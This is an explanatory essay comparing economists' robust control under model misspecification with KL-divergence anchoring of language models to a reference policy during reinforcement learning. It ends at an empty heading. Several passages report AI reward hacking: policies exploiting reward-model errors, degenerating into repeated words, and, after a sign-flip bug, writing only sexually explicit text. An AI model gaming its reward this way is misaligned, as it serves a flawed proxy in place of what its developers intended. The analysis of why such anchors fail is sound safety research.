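# What economists' robustness to model misspecification implies for anchoring AI policies to a reference model

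## Two uses of a reference model

Robust decision theory is the branch of economics that studies how to choose well when the model behind a choice may be wrong. Economists keep one probability model, the reference model, and ask how a decision would turn out if the truth were somewhere near it. Many AI developers do something that looks similar when they train a language model on a score they do not fully trust. They penalise the model for moving away from a frozen earlier version of itself, the reference policy. Both groups measure the departure with the same formula, which economists call relative entropy and AI researchers call Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The shared formula suggests that the penalty gives AI developers the economists' kind of protection, but whether it does depends on what each group holds fixed and what it lets vary.

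A central bank setting an interest rate might have a model that gives probabilities for next year's inflation and unemployment at each possible rate. The bank uses the model because it has nothing better, but distrusts it because households may respond to interest rates less than they used to, or in some way that nobody on the staff could write down. Misspecification is a gap of this kind between the model and the truth, one that the decision maker has not described. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) sets out what a decision maker in this position can do. The bank surrounds its model with "a cloud of other models that are difficult to distinguish from it". It imagines a malevolent opponent who picks the model in the cloud under which the bank's decision does worst, and chooses the rate that holds up best against this opponent. Relative entropy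 limits how far the opponent's model may be from the bank's, either through a penalty on each unit (multiplier preferences) or through a cap on the total (constraint preferences).

Suppose a developer wants to improve a language model that already writes fluent answers, and has a scoring model fitted to human judgements. The scores are right for most answers and wrong for some, and a language model trained on them for long enough tends to produce answers whose scores are too high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a failure called reference drift, in which the score rises steadily while results on a held-out test fall, typically between training steps 100 and 300. To limit this, the developer subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model's answers depart from those of a frozen copy of the original model.

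The bank distrusts its reference model, so it lets an imagined opponent distort the model within limits and looks for a decision that still works under the distortion. The developer distrusts the reward and treats the reference policy as the safer of the two. For the bank, the distribution that varies is over what the economy might do, which the bank does not control, so a small divergence from the reference means a modest error about the world. Training changes the developer's distribution, which is over what the AI system does, so a small divergence there means a modest change of behaviour.

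### KL divergence, support and absolute continuity

Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The density ratio P(x)/Q(x) gives, for each outcome x, how many times likelier it is under P than under Q. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, with P supplying the weights:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Suppose the bank's model Q gives a 10% chance of a recession next year, and a rival model P gives a 30% chance. Then KL(P||Q) = 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms.

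If P is true, this number is the average evidence, in log odds, that one year's observation provides for P over Q. Ten independent yearly observations provide about 1.5 nats, which moves even odds to roughly 5 to 1, so the bank still could not dismiss either model after a decade. Relative entropy therefore suits economists who want to identify the errors that a careful statistician could still be making.

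The order of the two distributions matters. KL(Q||P), with the same numbers, comes to 0.116 nats instead of 0.154. The gap widens as Q's probability of a recession shrinks, with P held at 30%:

| Chance of recession under Q | P measured against Q (nats) | Q measured against P (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 1% | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 0.1% | 1.46 | 0.350 |
| 0.0001% | 3.53 | 0.357 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.357 |

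The middle column rises slowly. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only about 2 nats. At zero the value becomes infinite, because the ratio 0.3/0 has no finite value. An outcome that Q itself rules out adds nothing, because it has no weight in an average taken under Q.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P gives zero probability to everything to which Q gives zero probability. For a finite list of outcomes, this means that P's support lies inside Q's. KL(P||Q) can be finite only if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Economists and AI developers both use the reference as Q, so the requirement applies to both. Hansen and colleagues state that requiring finite entropy leaves only alternatives that are absolutely continuous with respect to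 the reference model over any finite stretch of time.

Two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be far from each other, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* with an example, given here with illustrative numbers. A careful person never takes a certain action. A reference policy that imitates this person takes it 1% of the time, and a trained policy copies the reference exactly. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.01 nats for the person and 0 for the trained policy, but the divergence of the trained policy from the person is infinite.

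### How the anchor enters AI training

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to give probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response y gives the probability π(y|x) of the whole response to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers.

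Next they need a reward. For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, they can write it as a program that runs test cases. For other tasks, they have traditionally trained a reward model on human judgements. The Chinese company DeepSeek keeps this division in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with programmed checks for easily verified tasks and, for the rest, a language model that grades responses with rubrics. Either kind is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward (the value the designers care about) and can differ from it.

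In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the standard paradigm as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, together with on-policy distillation, which trains one model to match others on text that it generates itself.

KL anchoring changes what the reinforcement learning step maximises. With π0 for the reference policy, the objective is:

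maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π(·|x) || π0(·|x))]

The prompts x come from the training set and the responses y from π. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, a policy 10 nats from the reference needs an expected reward one unit higher than the reference's to match it on the objective. The policy that maximizes the objective is π0 reweighted by the exponential of r/β. Some developers set a limit on the divergence, called a KL budget, and adjust β during training to meet it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in the penalty form, with the fine-tuned model as the usual reference. It includes the penalty because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

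### Where the KL term came from

The term reached neural sequence models through work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes tended to wander, so they trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. They also kept a fixed copy of the original network as a "prior policy" and penalised divergence from it, on the grounds that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". The original data was not a complete guide either, so they wanted a method that treated neither the data nor the rewards as a perfect measure of success. They took the mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while staying near a given policy.

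Three years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same penalty to a reward learned from people. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the reward minus the KL penalty. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to stop the policy from straying too far from the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only the style and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the team used a sentiment classifier as the reward and left the penalty out, the policy produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". With the penalty in place, they adjusted β to hold the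 divergence at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing.

An accident in the same OpenAI project showed that an anchor can keep a policy's text fluent without keeping out unwanted content. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the policy towards natural language. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the reward reversed, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

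The usual justification for the penalty is still that it protects against a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls this its main purpose when the reward comes from human feedback. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest aim, presenting the penalty as a common way to stabilise optimisation and preserve what the model could already do. The penalty is also no longer universal. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every cutting-edge language model had one, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none at all, can give better results. Mathematical answers are easy to check by program, which may leave less for the penalty to guard against.

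### Four meanings of "novel" and "tail"

The zero in the last row of the table raises a doubt for a developer who does want protection from a faulty reward. An anchor built from density ratios takes all its information from what the reference policy does, so it may protect only against errors within that behaviour and leave novel behaviour and the tail uncovered. Whether this is so depends on which meanings of "novel" and "tail" are used.

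A novel action may be one that the reference model never takes, meaning π0(y|x) = 0. Few actions have exactly zero probability under a language model, because the last step of its computation gives every token some positive probability. The theoretical paper *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the base model gives every finite sequence positive probability. Exact zeros arise mainly by design, such as when developers block the least likely tokens from being sampled.

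Much more often, people call an action novel when the reference takes it very rarely. The KL divergence from the reference is then finite and depends on how often the trained policy takes the action. Suppose the reference produces a response once in a million attempts. A policy that produces it every time has a divergence of 13.8 nats. A policy that produces it a tenth of the time has a divergence of about 1.1 nats, although it produces the response 100,000 times more often than the reference does.

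The prompt can also be novel even when the response is ordinary. The objective averages reward and divergence over the training prompts, so a kind of situation that never occurs in them affects neither term. The reference policy still assigns probabilities in such a situation, but they are extrapolations. Cohen and colleagues argue that a predictor that imitates people by Bayesian reasoning must, in a new setting, assign meaningful probability to actions those people would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. The bank's model also has to extrapolate the first time the bank cuts interest rates below zero.

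"Tail" often refers instead to rare outcomes with extreme value, however common the action that leads to them. Kwa and colleagues mention an AI system that trades shares for profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A purchase of the sort that the reference policy makes every day can end in a ruinous loss, while a misspelling that it almost never makes does no harm. The heavy tail can belong to the true reward, as with trading profits, or to the proxy's error, as it would if a reward model gave an enormous score to a string of nonsense.

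## How economists make a decision robust to a wrong model

Economists use the imagined opponent, or adversary, to search for harmful errors that nobody could list in advance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the reference model's probabilities for the outcomes of each action.
2. For each action, let the adversary replace those probabilities with others that make the action turn out worse.
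3. Limit the replacement by relative entropy, either by charging the adversary for each nat or by giving it a fixed allowance.
4. Choose the action with the best worst case.
5. Inspect the probabilities that the adversary chose against that action, and ask whether an error of that kind is believable.

Hansen and colleagues use the malevolent adversary as a tool for finding out how fragile a decision rule is, so nobody has to believe that nature is hostile. The limit in the third step keeps the answer from being absurdly cautious. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter of Hansen and Sargent's textbook, warns that a decision maker who considers only best guesses will overlook adverse possibilities, while one who considers only bad outcomes may adopt extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

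### A price for entropy

Let Q be the reference model, P the adversary's replacement, and u(s) the utility of a given action in state s, a number for how good the outcome is. A decision maker with multiplier preferences values the action at

V(θ) = min over P: Σ P(s) u(s) + θ KL(P||Q)

The first term is expected utility under P, which the adversary lowers by moving probability towards bad states. Doing so raises the second term, a penalty of θ units of utility per nat. A high θ expresses trust in the reference model. When θ is infinite, the adversary keeps P equal to Q, and V is ordinary expected utility under Q.

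Calculus gives the adversary's best choice. Add a term λ(Σ P(s) − 1) to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each P(s) to zero:

u(s) + θ log[P(s)/Q(s)] + θ + λ = 0

The last two terms are the same in every state, so log[P(s)/Q(s)] equals −u(s)/θ plus a constant. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives

P*(s) = Q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ)

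The adversary exponentially tilts the reference model's probabilities towards low utility. If one state is worse than another by one unit of utility, the adversary multiplies the odds of the worse one by exp(1/θ). *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of lecture slides by Hansen and Sargent, calls the result a "statistical version of Murphy's law". The best policy under KL anchoring also exponentially tilts the reference policy, but towards high reward.

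To find the value, take logarithms of the formula for P*. They give log[P*(s)/Q(s)] = −u(s)/θ − log Z, so u(s) + θ log[P*(s)/Q(s)] equals −θ log Z in every state. The average over states is therefore −θ log Z as well. Since Z is the expectation of exp(−u/θ) under Q,

V(θ) = −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]

The adversary cannot do better with any other P, because its total for P is −θ log Z + θ KL(P||P*), and KL divergence is never negative. The decision maker needs only the reference model, the utilities and θ to use the formula, and doesn't have to search through alternative models.

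Suppose an action has utility 0 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01. The adversary multiplies the odds of the bad state by exp(10/θ), which is 2.7 at θ = 10 and 148 at θ = 2.

| θ | Worst-case probability of the bad state | Entropy used (nats) | Expected utility under the worst case | Value V(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.010 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.010 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
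| 5 | 0.069 | 0.077 | −0.69 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 2.09 | −6.00 | −1.81 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 4.56 | −9.96 | −5.40 |

The worst case changes abruptly because θ is in an exponent. Lowering θ from 10 to 5 raises the worst-case probability of the bad state from about 3% to 7%, and lowering it from 5 to 2 raises that probability to 60%. The fifth step is useful because of these jumps. A decision maker might well accept that a probability the model puts at 1% could really be 3% or 7%. If the worst-case probability is 60%, θ is probably too low, unless the model is very poor.

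V(θ) is the smallest total that the adversary can reach, so the action's expected utility is at least V(θ) − θ KL(P||Q) for any true distribution P. Suppose the bad state's true probability is 5%, which is 0.041 nats from the reference. At θ = 5, the guaranteed utility is −0.31 − 0.21 = −0.52, and the actual expected utility is −0.50. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, interpret θ as the rate at which performance can deteriorate as the error grows. A lower θ gives a lower V(θ), but the bound then falls more slowly as the divergence grows. The bound gives no guarantee if the divergence is infinite.

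### A budget for entropy

A decision maker with constraint preferences gives the adversary a budget of η nats, to use free of charge:

K(η) = min over P with KL(P||Q) ≤ η: Σ P(s) u(s)

The adversary again tilts the probabilities exponentially towards low utility, with θ set so that the tilt uses the whole budget. In the example, a budget of 2.09 nats leads to the same worst case as a penalty of θ = 2, in which the bad state has a 60% chance. But K is −6.00 and V is −1.81, because V includes the adversary's penalty of 2 × 2.09 = 4.19.

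A pair of formulas, which mathematicians call Legendre transforms, converts one problem into the other:

V(θ) = min over η ≥ 0: K(η) + θη

K(η) = max over θ ≥ 0: V(θ) − θη

An adversary penalized by θ per nat can first choose how much entropy to use and then use it to do the most harm, as the first formula describes. In the example with θ = 2, using no entropy leaves the total of expected utility and penalty at −0.10. Using 4.61 nats, enough to make the bad state certain, brings it to −10 + 9.21 = −0.79. The total is lowest, at −1.81, when the adversary uses 2.09 nats. In the second formula, θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy budget, which is the rate per nat at which a larger budget would let the adversary reduce utility.

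Hansen and colleagues prove that any problem that limits how far the adversary's model can be from the reference model has the same solution as some problem that instead penalizes the adversary for that distance. Their proof of the converse requires that the result be the same whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first. Under that condition, the robust choice is also the best choice for someone who simply believes the worst-case model.

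An insurance decision shows how far the agreement extends. Suppose the decision maker in the example can buy cover against the loss, at a price of 1 for full cover and proportionally less for partial cover. Anyone who trusted the reference model would buy none, since the expected loss is only 0.10. With θ = 2, the best choice is to cover 52% of the loss, which has a value of −0.71, compared with −1 for full cover and −1.81 for none. The worst-case probability of the bad state is then 10%, the probability at which the expected payout equals the price. The adversary's model has a relative entropy of 0.144 nats from the reference model.

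If a limit of 0.144 nats on relative entropy replaces the penalty, the worst-case probability is 10% at any level of partial cover. Every level of cover then has a worst-case value of −1, so 52% is still among the best choices. The two decision makers can therefore choose the same plan even though they rank the plans differently. The one who uses a penalty prefers 52% cover to full cover and full cover to none, while the one who uses a limit is indifferent among all three.

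The penalty and the budget also differ in how the adversary responds to the stakes. If the bad outcome is −1 instead of −10, an adversary facing a penalty of θ = 2 per nat uses only 0.002 nats and raises the probability of the bad state from 1% to 1.6%. If the outcome is −20, the adversary uses 4.56 nats and makes the bad state almost certain. With a budget of 2.09 nats, the adversary raises the probability to 60% in all three cases.

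*Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* favours the entropy limit η over the penalty θ as the more meaningful quantity, because economists can relate η to how hard two models are to tell apart with data, whereas θ means little without the utility function, the available plans and the reference model. If every utility doubles, for example, θ must also double to leave choices the same. The problem is much easier to solve with θ fixed, however, so the slides recommend choosing a θ, solving the problem, calculating how much entropy the adversary used, and trying another θ if that amount differs from η.

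### Decisions that unfold over time

A central bank sets interest rates again and again, and an error in its model can build up between meetings. Hansen and colleagues therefore let both the bank and the adversary act continuously. The simplest case has one state variable x, such as inflation. It drifts at a rate μ that depends on x and the bank's action c, and random shocks of size σ disturb it. The adversary can move the average of the shocks from zero to h. A shift of h standard deviations adds h²/2 nats of relative entropy per unit of time, so a small but persistent bias adds little at any moment.

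With δ for the discount rate and U for the current flow of utility, the value of being in state x satisfies

δV = max over c, min over h: U + θh²/2 + (μ + σh)V′ + σ²V″/2

Here V′ is the slope of the value function and V″ is its curvature. The adversary's best choice is h = −σV′/θ, which pushes the state in the harmful direction, and harder where the value is more sensitive to the state. Substituting this h into the equation removes the adversary and leaves one new term, −σ²(V′)²/(2θ).

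That term subtracts 1/(2θ) times the short-run variance of the future value. The same equation had already appeared in risk-sensitive control, an engineering method from the 1970s in which a decision maker trusts the model completely but has an extra dislike of variability. That decision maker therefore chooses the same plans as one who doubts the model. The static formula can also be read both ways, because −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)] is the sure amount that a person with constant risk aversion 1/θ would accept in place of the gamble.

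The equivalence makes computation easier, but it also means that behaviour alone may not reveal why someone is cautious. *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) gives the example of a household that saves out of an uncertain income, with numbers based on post-war American data. In the benchmark, the household trusts its income model and expects its consumption to stay level. When it fears that the model is misspecified, it forecasts income with the worst-case probabilities and saves more as a precaution. It then expects the gap between its consumption and the level that would fully satisfy it to shrink by 0.24% each period.

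A household that does not fear a wrong model would follow exactly the same savings plan as one that does if it were more patient, with a discount factor (the weight on utility one period ahead) of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971. Someone who sees only the savings plan therefore cannot tell fear of a wrong model from patience. The two households would still price risky future payments differently.

A budget over time needs more bookkeeping, because the adversary has to decide how much entropy to spend now and how much to save. Hansen and colleagues add a second state variable, continuation entropy, which records what remains. They illustrate it with two possible states next period, each with probability one half under the reference model. If the adversary gives the first state probability p, its current entropy r must cover the distortion and the average of the amounts r₁ and r₂ that it reserves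 for the two states:

r = I(p) + exp(−δ)[p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂]

I(p) is the KL divergence of the distorted probabilities from one half each. If r is 0.10 nats and there is no discounting, raising p to 0.6 uses 0.02 nats and leaves an average of 0.08 for later. The adversary can reserve 0.12 nats for the first state and 0.02 for the second, since 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.08. It will reserve more for the state in which later distortions would do more harm. In the solution, the adversary allocates the remaining entropy so that the multiplier θ on it stays constant, and the plan is the same as when θ is a fixed penalty on entropy.

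According to *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, if utility is discounted but entropy is not, the adversary exhausts its budget early and the concern for robustness fades with time. The slides discount both at the same rate to prevent this.

The economists Chen, Epstein and Schneider objected that constraint preferences are inconsistent over time. Their criticism applies if the adversary can later choose again from the whole original set of models. The original limit on entropy weights the entropy in each possible future by the probability that the adversary gives that future. Once one future has arrived, the adversary can choose a model under which it was extremely unlikely. Entropy in that future then hardly counts toward the limit, so the adversary can distort later probabilities almost arbitrarily.

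Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, reply that consistency is restored if the later decision maker inherits the remaining entropy and leaves past probabilities unchanged. They concede that this requires a form of commitment and that the inherited amount depends on futures that never happened. Chen and Epstein prefer a separate cap for each date and state, which needs no inherited record. But someone must then set every cap, and widening an overall entropy limit until it takes this form admits far too many models to be useful. Multiplier preferences, which penalize entropy instead of capping it, avoid the dispute because they are consistent over time by construction.

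### What the axioms add

Economists can replace the story of a person deciding against an adversary with axioms, which are conditions on the person's choices that an observer could check. The traditional axioms come from Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that a person satisfying them acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. One of them, the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions have the same consequences when some event occurs, those shared consequences should not affect which action the person prefers.

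In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, yet they prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both attitudes.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) allowed for this by letting a person hold a set of distributions and judge each action by the distribution that is worst for it. Their characteristic axiom, uncertainty aversion, is that someone indifferent between two uncertain actions should like a random mixture of them at least as much, because a mixture can hedge. The axioms don't determine which distributions belong in the set, and no distribution in it has special status. Hansen and colleagues build the set from one reference model and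 a budget η, which makes constraint preferences a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, weakened one of the conditions and obtained a broader family. It ranks actions by

min over P: Σ P(s) u(s) + c(P)

where the cost c(P) expresses how reluctant the person is to entertain P. If the cost is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the formula is Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If the cost is θ KL(P||Q), it gives multiplier preferences. This puts the price and the budget on a common footing, but the axioms leave the cost function almost unrestricted, so they give no reason to prefer relative entropy to some other measure.

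Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that adding the sure-thing principle back to the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues yields only multiplier preferences, provided that at least three separate events matter to the person. The sure-thing principle requires the value to be an average, under a single Q, of some transformation of utility. The other axioms imply that adding the same amount to utility in every state cannot change a ranking. Only exponential and linear transformations satisfy both requirements. The exponential one leads back to relative entropy through the formula for V(θ), and the linear one is ordinary expected utility, so any other cost function violates the sure-thing principle.

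Multiplier preferences can still produce Ellsberg's pattern, because the adversary can distort the unknown proportions but not the known ones. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a bet on the known urn is worth 0.50, and at θ = 1 a bet on either colour in the unknown urn is worth 0.38. In the unknown urn, the adversary lowers the chance of whichever colour the person bets on to 27%. The difference between 0.50 and 0.38 distinguishes a fear of misspecification from plain risk aversion, which would treat both urns alike. An experimenter who offers only bets with unknown odds cannot tell the two apart.

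Strzalecki's theorem justifies the use of relative entropy by appeal to the consistency of a person's choices. It is not evidence that the errors in real models tend to be small in relative entropy. Whether they are depends on the model and on how its builders went wrong.

### Why a doubtful central bank may act more forcefully

William Brainard made the classic argument in 1967 that a central bank unsure of its model should do less. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) restates it in a simple form. A shock x pushes inflation away from its target, and the bank can offset it by moving the interest rate by r. Each unit of r lowers inflation by k on average, but the effect is uncertain, with variance s². The bank minimises the expected squared miss by choosing r = kx/(k² + s²). With k = 1 and s² = 0.25, it offsets 80% of the shock, because a larger move would add more uncertainty.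 In robust control theory, the bank also doubts the probabilities of the different effects its policy could have, which Brainard assumes it knows.

Hansen and Sargent applied the robust procedure to Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy. Output depends on the previous period's interest rate and exchange rate. Inflation depends on its own past, past output and changes in the exchange rate. The exchange rate responds to the interest rate. The shocks to output and inflation each have a standard deviation of 1, and the shock to the exchange rate has a standard deviation of √2. The central bank tries to minimize the sum of the variances of inflation and output.

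Hansen and Sargent computed three interest-rate rules, with θ infinite, equal to 25 and about 12. The first is best if Ball's model is right. The other two do slightly worse in that case, but their performance declines more slowly as the model becomes more distorted, and they eventually do better than the first. The worst-case model for θ = 25 is fairly plausible, since a statistical test with 147 observations would confuse it with Ball's model a quarter of the time.

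The robust rules move interest rates more strongly than the ordinary rule does. Under the ordinary rule, most of the variance comes from slow swings in inflation and output. The adversary therefore does the most damage by making shocks persist, whereas Ball's model assumes that shocks are independent from one period to the next. A stronger response stops the resulting errors from accumulating.

As a simplified example, suppose that 80% of any inflation gap survives to the next period under a mild rule, and 50% under a firm one. If shocks average 0.1 points higher each period than the model predicts, the gap settles at an average of 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 points under the mild rule and 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 points under the firm one. The firm rule moves interest rates more than the bank would want if its model were right, but it limits the damage from an error that the bank would take years to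 notice.

Robust policy can also be cautious, however. Barlevy applies the worst-case criterion to a variant of Brainard's problem and finds the same restraint that Brainard did, for much the same reason. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found both results in a single estimated model of the American economy. Rules that guard against errors whose form can't be specified were more aggressive than the ordinary rule, while rules that guard against the worst consequences of misspecified dynamics were less aggressive. A central bank that knows only that it distrusts its model therefore can't tell whether to act more or less aggressively. It has to work out which errors would do the most harm under the policy it is considering.

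## What the economists' set of alternatives covers and omits

A central bank can look for the most harmful error only among the models its adversary may choose. Limiting the adversary by relative entropy admits many errors without the bank having to list them. But it excludes some errors completely, however low the bank sets θ or however high it sets the budget η.

### What finite entropy admits and excludes

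In a dynamic model, the adversary can make shocks feed back on the economy in any way that keeps entropy finite, including ways that are nonlinear or change from year to year. Hansen and colleagues point out that the reference model may therefore have missed how long outside influences persist or how they affect the economy over time. The economist describes this whole set of alternatives with a single number, θ or η.

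The adversary cannot use an event that the reference model gives zero probability, because exponential tilting leaves a zero probability at zero. Suppose the earlier action, with utility 0 at a probability of 0.99 and −10 at a probability of 0.01, has a third possible state with utility −100. If the model gives that state zero probability, the action's value at θ = 2 is still −1.81. If the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, the value falls to −58.6, because the adversary multiplies the odds of the third state relative to the utility-0 state by exp(50), which makes the third state almost certain. At θ = 10 the factor is only exp(10), and the value is −0.17 in both cases. Lowering θ therefore adds protection against an event only if the reference model gives that event a nonzero probability, however small.

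Other divergences built from density ratios often share this limit. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) uses a family of them that includes relative entropy and a measure based on squared deviations of the density ratio from one. Every member of the family gives an infinite penalty to a model that is not absolutely continuous with respect to the reference. Wasserstein sets, which limit how far probability moves between outcomes, can include such models.

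Continuous time brings a less obvious exclusion. In a diffusion, such as the bank's continuous-time model of inflation, finite entropy lets the adversary change the drift μ but not the volatility σ (the size of the shocks). Suppose that economists observe the process n times over T years. If the true drift is higher by h standard deviations a year, each observation provides h²T/(2n) nats of evidence on average, so the total is h²T/2 for any n. If the true variance is R times the model's, each observation provides ½(R − 1 − log R) nats, however short the interval, and the total grows in proportion to n. Over ten years, the totals are:

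| Observations | Drift higher by 0.3 standard deviations a year (nats) | Volatility higher by 10% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (40) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Monthly (120) | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Daily (2,500) | 0.45 | 24 |
| Continuous | 0.45 | infinite |

Anyone observing a diffusion continuously would learn its volatility exactly from an arbitrarily short stretch of data. Central banks receive many of their figures quarterly, and at that frequency the volatility error in the table is harder to detect than the drift error. The exclusion of volatility errors therefore comes partly from the mathematics of continuous time. In a discrete-time model, the adversary could change the volatility and incur the penalties in the table.

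Shige Peng developed a continuous-time theory that allows for doubt about volatility, and Epstein and Ji applied it to asset prices. Hansen and Sargent (2022) note in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that the theory's alternative models are not absolutely continuous with respect to one another, so the usual analysis of likelihood ratios does not apply. Requiring finite entropy also excludes sudden jumps, because a diffusion gives them zero probability.

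### Why more data does not remove the doubt

Hansen and colleagues require absolute continuity only over finite intervals. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time can both produce any finite sequence of tosses, so the two models are absolutely continuous over any finite interval. This fails over an infinite sequence, because the share of heads settles at 50% for one coin and 60% for the other, and each model gives zero probability to the long-run share that the other makes certain. If the coin is fair, each toss adds an average of 0.020 nats of evidence against the biased model, and the total grows without limit.

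A requirement covering the whole future would exclude permanent errors of this kind and allow only errors that fade. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that when the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a person's beliefs in this stronger sense, the person's forecasts eventually merge with the true probabilities. Under this requirement, a bank that waited long enough would have little error left to guard against.

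Discounting keeps permanent errors in the set of alternatives. If each toss counts for 5% less than the one before, the total divergence between the coins is 0.41 nats instead of infinity, which fits within an adversary's modest budget. Hansen and colleagues have in mind a decision maker whose impatience outweighs the eventual ability to learn which model fits better. Such a person has good reason to guard against an error that could be detected only with an endless record.

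### Several models, all of them doubted

An economist who uses a single reference model has to treat a specific rival theory the same way as a statistical deviation with no theory behind it. Hansen and Sargent separate the two into structured and unstructured models. Structured models have a stated rationale and few parameters. For example, households might respond strongly to interest rates in one structured model and weakly in another. Unstructured models are included only because they are statistically close to a structured one.

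Let M be the set of structured models. The criterion for valuing an action is

V = min over P: Σ P(s) u(s) + θ × [min over Q in M: KL(P||Q)]

The adversary pays only for the distance from P to the nearest structured model. Changing the order of the two minimisations gives a formula that is easier to compute:

V = min over Q in M: −θ log E_Q[exp(−u/θ)]

The minimum over M represents aversion to ambiguity, meaning not knowing which structured model is best. The penalty θ represents the fear that all of them are wrong. If θ is infinite, the decision maker takes the worst case over M alone. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude misspecification neutral, since the decision maker may suspect that every model is wrong but does not act on it. If M has only one member, the formula gives multiplier preferences.

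Suppose one structured model gives the loss of 10 a probability of 1% and another gives it 5%. Someone who trusts the first model values the action at −0.10. Someone who doesn't know which model is right, but trusts that one of them is, values it at −0.50. Adding a fear of misspecification with θ = 5 lowers the value to −1.39 and raises the worst-case probability of the loss to 28%.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from comparisons that a cautious person could accept without hesitation. One action is safely better than another if it has the higher multiplier value under every structured model. Many pairs of actions cannot be ranked this way, and the criterion comes from treating those remaining choices cautiously. In a 2023 article, Hansen and Sargent argue that when the uncertain states are the parameters of statistical models, the earlier axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues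 and of Strzalecki describe doubt about how much weight each model deserves, not about whether each model's own predictions are right.

Structured models can also widen the set's coverage. The penalty is finite if P is absolutely continuous with respect to at least one of them, so the set can cover an event that one model rules out if another allows it. A bank whose main model has no deflationary spiral can add a model that has one, but only if somebody has thought of the spiral.

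*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the two-layer approach to games that people play repeatedly while seeing only part of what their opponents do. In equilibrium, each player chooses a best response to a set of structured conjectures that the player's own observations cannot refute. More informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not consistently do so.

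Formenti also finds that a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies may not survive when players fear misspecification. Such an equilibrium relies on players being indifferent between actions with equal expected utility, and this fear can make them prefer one action even when their conjectures are correct. For example, a sure payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1 have the same expected utility, but at θ = 1 the gamble has a multiplier value of −0.43.

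### Sims on implausible worst cases and neglected errors

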